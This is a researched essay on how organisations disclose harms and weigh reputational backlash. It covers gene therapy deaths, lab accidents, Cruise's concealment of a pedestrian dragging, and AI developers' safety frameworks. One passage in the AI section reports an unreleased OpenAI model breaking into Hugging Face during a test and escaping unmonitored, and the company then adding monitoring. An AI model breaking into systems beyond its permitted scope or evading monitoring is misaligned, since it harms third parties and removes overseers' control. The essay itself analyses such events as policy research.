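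Some researchers probably failed to report harm because the rules confused them. FDA did not require an urgent report of a death that doctors had expected from cancer, but NIH did. Other researchers knew what NIH required and tried to keep their reports from the public. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the report of a working group set up after Jesse Gelsinger's death, found that many investigators and sponsors had either sent nothing or marked their reports confidential. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions an investigator who asked officials to treat a patient's death as confidential.

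Companies could defend such requests as protecting trade secrets. In a news story republished by the policy institute IATP, a spokesman for the drug company Schering-Plough said that three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger had suffered serious side effects, but would give few details. A company may have good reason to hide how it makes a virus, but it is much harder to see how a competitor would gain an unfair advantage from learning that a patient's liver had failed.

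At a meeting on 2 and 3 September 1999, ten days before Gelsinger's infusion, NIH's advisory committee agreed that researchers should not mark any part of an adverse event report as confidential. It argued that patients considering a trial needed the information.

### What the sanctions and new rules changed

Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the FDA suspended all eight of the Pennsylvania institute's trials in January 2000. The institute closed in 2002. Gelsinger's family sued and settled for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university agreed to pay the government $517,496, and a children's hospital involved in the trial paid $514,622. Neither the institutions nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing. Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with patients until 2010.

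The payments were small compared with the money at stake. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive shares worth about $13.5 million, though their price later collapsed. The institute responsible lost eight trials, which was a heavier penalty than the payments. The FDA also put two similar cancer trials on hold, but the advisory committee recommended that research with adenoviruses continue with more caution.

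Donna Shalala, the US health secretary, cited harm to the field as a reason to protect patients better. She warned that if researchers could not guarantee patients' safety, public support for gene therapy "will evaporate". By the time she made this argument, researchers could no longer control the news.

Reporting was harder to reform. Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, described resistance to new standards even within NIH's advisory committee. Most of the NIH working group wanted both agencies to use the same criteria and deadlines, and wanted experts to analyse the data before publication. Three members dissented and asked for immediate electronic reports of every serious event, whether or not anyone blamed the treatment, and for prompt publication without patients' names.

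The majority's approach was easier to follow and less likely to alarm people with deaths that had other causes. The dissenters' approach gave researchers less freedom to decide that a death was unrelated to the treatment, which they may misjudge if they want the treatment to succeed. In March 2004, NIH and FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials, which also let researchers report adverse events to both agencies through one system. NIH dropped its separate reporting requirement in 2019 because it thought FDA's oversight was enough. After that, the public depended much more on companies for information about deaths in their trials.

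### Did gene therapy lose ten years?

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?* (2019) notes that many accounts say Gelsinger's death set gene therapy back a decade. One example is Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*.

Gene therapy had serious problems before 1999. An NIH review in 1995 found problems with every vector, the virus or other carrier used to deliver genes, and found that researchers didn't understand how vectors interacted with the body. Trials also continued after the 1999 death. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 2,335 trials worldwide between 1989 and 2015 and found that the yearly number did not grow steadily. An uneven count can reflect fear, stricter rules, scientific failure or a shortage of money.

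A second disaster makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the first. In July 2000 the NIH working group praised a treatment that seemed to have cured children born without a working immune system. Several children who received this kind of treatment later developed leukaemia. *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of Australian regulation, says that all similar trials in the United States and Europe stopped from 2002 to 2003. Some of the "lost decade" was therefore due to these leukaemia cases, which involved a different vector from the first disaster.

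The same review says that safer vectors became available from 2007 and that successful treatments for inherited blindness, haemophilia and blood cancers followed. *Small populations, big impact*, a recent review of treatments for rare diseases, calls press coverage of setbacks understandable but argues that people sometimes overreacted to it, delaying progress for patients with few alternatives. It also says that Gelsinger's death led researchers to rethink their assumptions and improve trial design and monitoring.

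Early results with adeno-associated virus (AAV), which became one of the field's main vectors, already looked promising when the working group wrote in 2000, so the pause doesn't fully explain why vectors improved. But the investigations did reveal how badly researchers had been sharing information, and the old arrangements seem unlikely to have caught the next problem sooner. The death probably slowed some research and made some of it safer, but nobody has shown how many patients gained or lost overall.

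### Sarepta and the third death

In 2025 the gene therapy company Sarepta Therapeutics told its regulator about a trial participant's death but left it out of a presentation to investors. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a $3.2 million treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June the company stopped supplying it for patients who couldn't walk. Then a 51-year-old man died of liver failure in a trial of SRP-9004, Sarepta's experimental treatment for another muscle disease. Both products used the same type of adeno-associated virus (AAV) to deliver genes into cells.

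| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 June | Sarepta tells FDA that the man's condition is life-threatening |
| 3 July | Sarepta tells FDA that he has died |
| 16 July | Sarepta tells investors that it is cutting 500 jobs and dropping SRP-9004, but does not mention the death |
| 17 July | The press reports the death |
| 18 July | FDA suspends related trials and asks Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys; Sarepta refuses |
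| 22 July | Sarepta pauses all US shipments |

The first two dates come from Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025), which says the company had also informed clinicians and leaders of patient organisations. Most families learned of the death from BioCentury's *Third death from a Sarepta gene therapy* (2025) or the news stories that followed.

On a hastily arranged call the next day, investors asked why they had heard nothing on 16 July. Chief executive Doug Ingram answered that the death was "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", according to Fierce Biotech's *Analysts demand transparency after Sarepta's roundabout disclosure of 3rd patient death*. He said that companies normally discuss such events when they present a trial's full results. He also argued that the death revealed nothing new about Elevidys, because the man had received a different product at a different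 dose and Sarepta had already warned of liver damage.

Ingram's argument has some force, because all three patients who died could no longer walk, and Sarepta was now supplying Elevidys only for patients who still could. But the FDA thought the shared virus important enough to group the deaths together. It also withdrew a special status it had given Sarepta's technology, because it no longer had enough evidence that the company could safely reuse the virus in other products.

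Whether Sarepta concealed the death depends on who was entitled to know. The regulator knew, so the case differs from the missing reports of 1999. But families deciding about Elevidys also had a strong claim to know. Patients can generally receive an AAV treatment only once, because the body becomes immune to the virus. A family that chose Elevidys in early July therefore could not reverse the decision after reading the news. Courtney Rice, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*, said that Sarepta had withheld knowledge of the death from the patient community.

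FDA had known of the death since 3 July but did not act until the day after the public found out. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair suspected that it was reacting to the outcry, since they knew of no new evidence about patients who could walk. FDA attributed its action to the three deaths and new safety concerns. If the analysts were right, other companies have learned that a regulator may tolerate a death it knows about until a newspaper reports it, which gives even a company that tells regulators everything more reason to keep deaths from the public.

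A week later, FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys. BioCentury's *Elevidys timeline raises questions about Sarepta’s and FDA’s decisions and disclosures* (2025) questioned what the company and the agency had chosen to make public. FDA then concluded that the treatment had not caused the boy's death, and at the end of July Sarepta resumed shipments for patients who could walk.

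### What the silence cost, and whom

Sarepta's shares fell by almost 36% on 18 July, to $14.07, according to MedCity News' *Sarepta CEO* (2025). Investors were reacting to the death, the silence and the news that FDA wanted shipments to stop, so the fall doesn't show how much the silence alone contributed. The shares had already dropped from about $125 at the start of the year to about $22 before the third death became public. Of investors surveyed after that week, 85% rated management's credibility at 2 or lower on a scale of 1 to 10.

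The damage was still visible in early 2026, when BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has ‘Gone on Too Long’ as Competitors Catch Up* described falling Elevidys sales, frustrated parents and analysts who doubted that the treatment worked. Doubts about whether it worked began before the deaths, because Elevidys had missed the main goal of two important trials. Ingram announced in February that he would retire, and the company named a successor in July (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

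The evidence of harm to other companies is mixed. Sami Corwin, an analyst at William Blair, wrote that Sarepta's lack of transparency was harming the wider field of AAV gene therapy. BioCentury's *Another Jesse Gelsinger moment for gene therapy?* (2025) compared Sarepta's case to Gelsinger's in its title. But investment had fallen sharply well before the scandal. *Gene therapy pullback looks like an opportunity to some investors*, published by the investment firm EQT, reports that venture funding fell from $10.7 billion in 2021 to around $4 billion in 2024, and was $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

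Some competitors may have gained. REGENXBIO and Solid Biosciences were both developing AAV treatments for Duchenne, and Rice told BioSpace that parents were "hungry for an alternative". Parents of a child with a fatal disease can't easily give up on a whole class of treatments. Spillover is probably smaller when customers badly need what the field sells and can tell suppliers apart.

### Laboratory accidents nobody counts

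No one knows what share of their accidents biology laboratories report. American reporting rules apply mainly to a list of dangerous germs and toxins and to research with recombinant DNA, so a researcher who catches an ordinary germ at work may not appear in any national record. NIH discovered the underreporting in gene therapy by writing to the people running the trials and comparing their answers with its files. Nobody has done the same for all laboratories, and an infected worker may not know whether the germ came from the laboratory or from a relative.

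A laboratory may fail to report harm even when the rules clearly require it. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning equipment in a laboratory that worked with the bacterium. The university had to report the infection to the federal government but did not. A campaign group exposed the case the following year through public records requests. The government suspended the university's work with dangerous germs, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine.

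The case shows that an accident can stay hidden for a year in a country with reporting rules and open records. Known cases can't tell us how common this is, because they exclude accidents that are still hidden. A laboratory with many reports may be careless, or it may be honest about its accidents. Staff reports at Michigan's hospitals rose during their campaign for openness, which suggests that honesty can increase the number of reports.

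### "Unnecessary harm to science"

In most of these cases, nobody wrote that they were considering the field's reputation. An email from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is an exception. In early February 2020, a group of virologists and health officials confidentially discussed whether the virus might have come from a laboratory. The Intercept's *Evolution of a Theory* (2023) published their emails after a lawsuit forced NIH to release them unredacted.

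On 2 February the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier wrote that the virus was highly unlikely to have a non-natural origin, and gave scientific reasons. He warned that further debate about the accusation that people had engineered and released it would distract leading researchers and cause "unnecessary harm to science in general", and to Chinese science especially. He doubted that the group needed to discuss the question again soon.

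Fouchier gave his reasons for thinking there had been no accident, and he was not hiding one. If he was right, he had good reason to worry about a backlash against virologists, because it would have rested on a false belief. But the harm to science would have been far greater if the accusation had been true, so anyone who treats that harm as a reason to delay an inquiry has the most reason to delay when there is most to find. Fouchier also had a personal stake in his profession's reputation, because his own bird flu experiments had caused a public controversy.

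The group did not take his advice. Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, replied the same day that they couldn't wait. He said he didn't know how the virus had evolved, but many people were worried and social media might distort the question further. Both scientists feared the public's reaction, which led one to suggest less discussion and the other to want it sooner. The discussion Fauci wanted also took place in private.

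The emails are evidence that a scientist gave the standing of his field as a reason to avoid a debate. They don't settle where the virus came from, which remains in dispute. The argument over what officials knew also continues. Senator Paul's office (2026), which takes one side, announced that a Senate committee had voted on 6 August to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to answer questions. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law who favours a natural origin, told The Intercept that the public should have had the emails earlier.

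## How have autonomous vehicle companies reported crashes?

A crash on a public street is harder to hide than an infection in a laboratory, because police, paramedics and passers-by see it. But the company that runs the car often has the only full recording of what its software did. Developers of self-driving cars have therefore had little control over whether the public hears about a serious crash, but much more over how much the public learns about it.

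### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit her at 39 miles per hour. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone.

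The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame, found causes beyond the employee's conduct. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had left emergency braking to the employee. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system, partly because the two companies' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

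A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors.

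Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the fatal crash in Arizona, and the state's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. In May the company closed its Tempe operation and dismissed 300 test drivers, according to *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018). When it resumed testing in December, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, drove no faster than 25 miles per hour, put two employees in each car and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision.

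Toyota and Nvidia also paused testing. A Toyota spokesman told The Japan Times (2018) that the company stopped its tests on American public roads because the crash might have "an emotional effect on our test drivers". Nvidia, which supplied Uber's chips, wanted to learn more about the crash before resuming, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* (2018). Ford and General Motors kept testing, according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*.

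### How long the fear lasted

The share of American drivers who told the motoring organisation AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in December 2017. By April 2018 it had risen to 73%, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) found that the share of adults who thought self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose from 36% in January to 50% just after the crash. A Tesla driver also died on 23 March while using the company's driver-assistance system, so both polls probably measured a reaction to two crashes.

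Unlike the laboratory experiments on spillover, the online survey in *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) followed opinion over time. It opened about two weeks before Herzberg's death in 2018 and ran until the end of April. After the crash, people's general impression of the cars, trust, acceptance and sense of safety all fell. The first three recovered within about a month, but the sense of safety had not recovered when the survey ended.

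Fear later rose again without another crash as famous as the one in Tempe. AAA's figure went from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023 (Automotive Fleet, 2023), and InsideEVs gives 61% for 2025. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that people had also become less comfortable with robotaxis over a longer period. A single crash can evidently frighten people, but it explains only part of how they feel years later.

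The crash alone does not explain why two bills on self-driving cars failed to become law. The House of Representatives had passed one in September 2017 to let companies put more of the cars on the road. According to Morning Consult, several senators were blocking a similar bill over safety and security concerns. They had begun to do so before Herzberg died.

### What companies must report

When NTSB finished its investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was still asking developers for voluntary safety assessments. In June 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies that make or operate automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time. It also applies to makers of driver-assistance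 systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The 30-second window means a company must still report such a crash if its software handed control back just before impact. For automated systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies report most lesser crashes of automated vehicles monthly. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if only from an unconfirmed news story. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

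NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential:

- the version of the driving software
- whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for
- the narrative, which describes what happened

An engineer at a rival company would probably want to read exactly these three items. Without them, a reader can learn from a report that someone died on a particular kind of road, but not why.

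NHTSA's crash-reporting order has become less demanding since 2021, when companies had 24 hours to report a serious crash (FleetOwner). An amendment allowed five days for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment abolished the one-day deadline and stopped requiring a report when a driver-assistance crash led only to a tow (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). But a 2026 paperwork filing by NHTSA still uses the 2025 terms, and the agency has announced a plan to turn the order into a permanent rule (Mondaq).

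The order doesn't require companies to report near misses because it covers only events with a physical impact. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. Even if the allegation is true, the order did not require Tesla to report the speeding unless a car hit something.

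### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath because, according to Cruise, its software had classified the frontal collision as a side impact. She survived with serious injuries.

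Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, reconstructs the day after the crash almost hour by hour.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise executives had a legitimate complaint and a short video that proved it, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". Just after midnight, staff drafted a line telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", not yet knowing that this was misleading.

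At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved again with the woman beneath it. At 6:00 more than 100 employees attended a meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. Some thought an edit would damage Cruise's credibility, and the head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop.

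Regulators got more information than reporters, but in a form that was easy to miss. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA's questions, a Cruise lawyer thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full 45-second video so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball", and to discuss the dragging if NHTSA asked. But when an employee played it for NHTSA over a poor internet connection, the picture kept freezing or going blank. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours.

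In other briefings, city transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only part of the video, and Quinn Emanuel couldn't determine which version Cruise had played. Some Cruise employees learned of the dragging "on the fly" as they watched the video with the officials they were briefing, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

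On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the allegation the next day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

### Motive and culture at Cruise

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that executives had fixated on correcting the story about who caused the crash, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But it did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

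That last finding deserves some caution. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and some former employees declined to speak to it. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which a bad internet connection can't explain. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

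The messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes are about Cruise's own reputation, at a time when it wanted to expand in San Francisco, and not about the reputation of self-driving cars in general. They still show how a justified complaint about bad press can lead to a misleading account. People who felt that the public had wrongly blamed them for the collision talked about the Nissan and left out what their own car did next.

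On 3 October Cruise engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record didn't justify grounding them, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case". The cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for another three weeks. In November Cruise recalled 950 of them to change the software.

### The price of the crash and the price of the silence

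Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Its fines were much smaller, and all of them were for what it had told officials rather than for the collision. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle a case that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. The state's utilities commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA then imposed a penalty of $1.5 million, and the Justice Department a criminal fine of $500,000. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million.

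Losing permission to operate cost Cruise far more. *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (OPB, 2024) reported that Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city and that Vogt and other executives resigned. Cruise also dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service, so Cruise's silence can't explain the whole loss.

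The silence can't fully explain the suspension either, because the DMV said both that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were unsafe. A company that openly described how its car had dragged someone might still have had to stop until it fixed the software. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian largely because of Uber's own failings, and the company was testing on public roads again nine months later. Cruise's driverless service never returned, even though another driver had caused the first collision. However, the two companies faced different regulators, and Uber's recovery ended when it gave up its self-driving division in 2020.

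Cruise gained very little by not disclosing the dragging, because its version of events lasted only three days. In the earlier model's terms, the chance of discovery was close to one, since more than 100 employees knew and the car had recorded everything. One engineer noted that even an outsider could tell the car had moved by comparing its video with footage on social media. Cruise would have done better to disclose the dragging even if it cared only about itself.

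Other companies suffered less than Cruise did after its crash. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits in San Francisco and later expanded to Los Angeles. Public fear of self-driving vehicles, as measured by AAA, was lower in 2025 than before the crash. Regulators who can examine each company separately have less need to punish one for another's actions.

### Waymo's mileage and Tesla's redactions

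In 2020 Waymo published an account of 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona. It listed 18 collisions and 29 more that, in simulations, would have happened if a human driver had not taken over. No rule required Waymo to publish those 29 near misses. Waymo now regularly publishes its driverless mileage by city alongside its crashes, so outsiders can calculate crash rates and check the crashes against NHTSA's files.

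Waymo's researchers estimated in a 2025 paper that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second estimate is less certain because serious crashes are rare. Waymo also chose the human comparison, although it published the method.

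In 2022 Waymo went to court to stop the California DMV from releasing parts of its permit application, including how its cars handle emergencies. It argued that these were trade secrets, and a judge sided with it. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo promptly published an account of the crash that was useful and also made the company look good. It said the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

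Tesla has used NHTSA's permission to redact much more freely. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, and a Dutch file on the system is also sealed. The software or the drivers might have stopped the cars, or something might have broken. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and engineers at other companies can't tell from the public report whether their own cars need one.

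At least some of Tesla's robotaxi reports are easier to read. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla filed four reports in July, including one about a collision classified as involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The remote operator's involvement matters because a human mistake needs a different fix from a software mistake.

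A company with good numbers finds it easier to publish them, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that buyers should be suspicious of companies that don't publish. But Tesla also publishes numbers, advertising that its driver-assistance software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter very critical of Tesla, says that the methods behind such figures understate crashes. Publishing is therefore a weak sign of candour unless outsiders can check the figures, or the company commits to releasing them before it knows the results.

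### Eight crashes in how many miles?

Tesla's Cybercab, a car built to drive itself, had eight crashes in the first two months of its taxi service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). If 100 cars had each driven 100 miles a day for 60 days, that would be one crash every 75,000 miles; with 500 cars, it would be one every 375,000 miles. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how far their fleets drive, so readers can't work out the actual crash rate from the crash reports alone.

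Driver-assistance crashes raise the same problem on a larger scale. Based on figures in the newsletter Motorhead, Tesla crashes that set off an airbag rose from about 350 in the first nine months of 2025 to 950 in the same months of 2026. Motorhead says that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But the share of miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% to 42%, and city streets are harder to drive on. If cars crashed three times per million miles in cities and once per million miles on highways, this shift would raise the average rate from 1.72 to 1.84, or by 7%, even if the software had not changed. A shift of that size can explain only a small increase in the crash rate.

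Comparisons with human drivers can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. Many people never tell the police about a scraped bumper, whereas a robotaxi company must report one to NHTSA if the repair will probably cost more than $1,000. The reports also include crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary robotaxi. Readers need a report's narrative to identify these crashes, so a company that redacts it may make its own cars look worse.

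Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Tesla's cars can send it crash data automatically, and it then has to report what it learns. A manufacturer whose cars send nothing may find out about a crash only when a customer complains or sues. Ranking driver-assistance systems by the number of reports would therefore penalise the companies that collect the most data. NHTSA says that companies have also filed some driver-assistance crashes as crashes of automated systems, and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the records.

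## Do AI developers weigh backlash against direct harm when they set priorities?

AI companies clearly prepare for a backlash, and some researchers have met resistance to alarming findings. There is much less evidence that anyone ranks risks by the damage they would do to the whole field. The evidence comes from the companies' written policies, reporting on their private planning, and statements by current and former employees. After Cruise's crash, a law firm used executives' messages to reconstruct the few hours in which they decided what to say about it. Nobody has published a comparable record of how AI developers decide, over months, which risks to work on.

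### What the safety frameworks count

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk passes five tests, none of which concerns reputation. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

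An industry's losses after a backlash might count as economic damage, but they would probably fail the last test. In the Larkfield story, legislators took six weeks to suspend hospital agents, and they could lift the suspension at any time.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its categories are cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

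Other developers' frameworks have a similar focus. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) covers matters such as weapons thresholds and outside reviewers since 2023, but not reputation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

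Nothing in the written policies therefore suggests that developers formally count harm to the field, but the policies are weak evidence of what developers do in practice. Larkfield's two overdoses and $3 million of repairs would fall far below both of OpenAI's thresholds, yet they were enough to close a market. OpenAI says that it also works on many harms too small for its Preparedness Framework. A backlash is most likely to outweigh the direct harm in these smaller cases, which the framework's five tests don't cover. A company also has a good reason to leave reputation out of a public safety document, because counting its own industry's losses as a safety cost would look self-serving.

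OpenAI's response to a recent failure shows how hard it is to infer motives from conduct. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing needs.

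In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gives growing risk as its reason for the monitoring, but the breach was also very embarrassing. Concern about either direct harm or headlines would have led a developer to adopt the monitoring, so the decision doesn't show which concern mattered more.

### Reputation in Claude's instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave. It asks Claude to take into account the legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it helps or advises people. It should also push back if Anthropic asks for something unethical.

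This passage concerns Anthropic's reputation, not the field's. It guides Claude's behavior in a particular conversation or task and doesn't affect how Anthropic divides its research budget. A model that followed it might decline to write something that would embarrass Anthropic if a newspaper reported it, but should still help a journalist with a critical article about the company. The line between those cases can be hard to draw. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes the treatment of Anthropic's interests among the questions he thinks need discussion in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

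### Rehearsing the "day after"

Companies also plan for a backlash against the whole industry. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately worked through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

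The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down but would run into difficulties. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download capable models that would keep working if the companies' services shut down.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI has confirmed that it runs exercises, but the claim that executives rehearse for a public revolt depends on Axios's unnamed sources.

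The planning mainly involves educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. In the earlier model, a developer could make incidents less likely to happen or less likely to become public. Lobbying adds the option of reducing *R*, the harm to the field once the public knows.

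Suppose that spending 1 on lobbying cuts *R* from 90 to 45. The developer's expected cost falls from 8.2 to

0.10 × (10 + 0.8 × 45) = 4.6.

The second approval step costs 3 but would now save only 2.3, so the developer would no longer add it. Preparing for a backlash can therefore weaken the case for prevention even if nobody hides anything.

It is unknown whether this happens at real companies, and Curi does not report that any of them cut safety work. Briefing lawmakers may also help the public. If the legislators in the Larkfield story had understood how agents differ, they might have suspended only Larkfield's, and the rival's patients would have kept a useful safeguard. But lawmakers who learn about AI mainly from the companies may come to prefer the laws those companies want.

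### Embarrassing outputs and rarer dangers

Critics often complain that AI developers work too hard on stopping chatbots from saying offensive things, because screenshots make headlines, and not hard enough on dangers that could kill many people. Counting reputational harm to the field would push a developer toward these priorities, though how far depends on its other beliefs.

Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance of an embarrassing output that does $1 million of direct harm and $50 million of harm to the field, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $200 billion of each.

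| Expected yearly cost | Direct harm only | With harm to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing output | $0.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Catastrophe | $200 million | $400 million |

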